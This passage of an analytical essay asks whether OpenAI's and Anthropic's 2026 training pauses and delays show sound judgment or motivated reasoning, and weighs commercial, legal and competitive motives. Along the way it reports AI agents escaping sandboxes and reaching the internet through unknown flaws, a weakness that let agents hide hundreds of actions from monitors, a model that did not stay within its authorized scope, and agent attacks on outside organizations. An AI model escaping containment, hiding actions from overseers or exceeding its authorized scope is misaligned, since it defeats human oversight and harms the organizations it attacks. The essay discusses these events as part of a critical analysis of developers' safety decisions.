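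OpenAI's halt to some Astra work is better evidence against the bias account. The company put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. It halted the work when it had established only that Astra might be able to do serious damage, and a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold eleven days later.

OpenAI's caution in August came after an attack, which would make even an unbiased developer more cautious, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have taken the same evidence seriously in June. In the earlier examples, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 wasn't enough to stop a developer whose starting estimate was 2%. If a recent attack had already raised that estimate to 6%, the same signal would have taken it to about 11%, well over the 5% threshold.

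The September pause followed a near miss, since the model's internet access was limited and OpenAI reported that it had contained the incident. OpenAI treated the escape as a warning and set teams of agents to look for other ways out, whereas NASA had treated burned seals as proof of a safety margin. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents could "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". They used previously unknown flaws. The pause was therefore not needless, though short.

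Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether the company restarted too soon. It resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

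OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against the bias account. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A company looking for an excuse to proceed could have blamed the tests or released the model with a warning, but OpenAI canceled the release it had planned for the following month. However, an incident involving the new model would have been very embarrassing after that summer's events.

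### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training seems the hardest case for the bias account to explain, because no incident prompted it. The company moved pre-training, the most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

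UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. As of early December, the delay hadn't ended.

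In February, Anthropic had dropped its binding promise to pause, so it was now acting voluntarily. There was no immediate trigger, but Anthropic had already seen harm. Its own models had broken into three organizations, and in his September essay Amodei had urged every developer to act as if it had suffered the Hugging Face attack itself. The evidence was much less ambiguous in November than it had been in the spring.

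Some earlier delays are better tests because they came before the attacks. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also withheld its most powerful model from the public, although The Next Web points out that it later released the model and filed for a stock market listing. These cases are good evidence that developers don't always wait for a disaster, but they don't show how often developers act on uncertain evidence or whether they delay long enough when they do.

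### Other reasons to slow down

A company may also slow down because doing so is good for business, in which case we learn little from the slowdown about how it interprets evidence. Amodei's September essay immediately drew this suspicion. He argued for slowing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how badly agents could behave. The attack had done little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a pessimistic reading for the head of an AI company, who could have dismissed the attack as a rival's mistake.

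Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A company in the lead has obvious reasons to favor limits that would make it harder for others to catch up. Alberto (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*) reports that reactions to the essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy to saying its proposal went nowhere near far enough.

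The replies partly followed the interests of the people who made them. Sam Altman, who ran the other leading company, agreed that developers should slow the pace. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was further behind, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though ETV Bharat reported that he also cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips, disagreed with the call to slow down. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, neither of whom was in the lead, both supported Amodei. Musk may have given up little by doing so, since he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

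Outside pressure could also explain some of the pauses. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted during the August lull that the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the employees' open letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety. Fear of lawsuits could also have contributed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might want compensation.

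Financial incentives could also favor a slowdown. Each generation of models costs far more than the last, and the journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down therefore helps AI companies, because investors can more easily see how the companies will become profitable. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, eleven days before it announced the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, reports that the shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. We can't attribute the rise to the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index on the same day.

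The suspicion that Anthropic wants to freeze its lead fits its proposed laws better than its delay. A law could hold rivals back, but a delay that binds only Anthropic gives them six weeks to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as a way to show that it believes in the principles it wants Congress to adopt. A short delay could be both a sincere precaution and a way to make that case with fairly little sacrifice.

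Competition can also keep a company from slowing down without distorting its judgment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the September pause as having a "real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed similar standards. An agreement among competitors to slow down may also break antitrust law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The lack of a joint slowdown is therefore poor evidence that the companies don't see the danger.

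These rival explanations make it hard to test for motivated reasoning. If a company ignores a danger, we can point to its commercial interests, and if it pauses, we can say that lawsuits, employees or investors had made pausing attractive. Because the theory can explain either decision after the fact, neither decision tests it. Researchers would have to write down beforehand which decision a company's interests favored, and then check whether the company interpreted the evidence in favor of that decision.

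A list of pauses also leaves out the signals that companies saw and did nothing about. Suppose ten ambiguous signals justified a pause in 2026 and developers paused for four. Outsiders would see four cautious decisions and might never hear about the other six signals. METR's staff inside Anthropic could start counting both kinds of signal, because they can see some of them before anyone knows the outcome.
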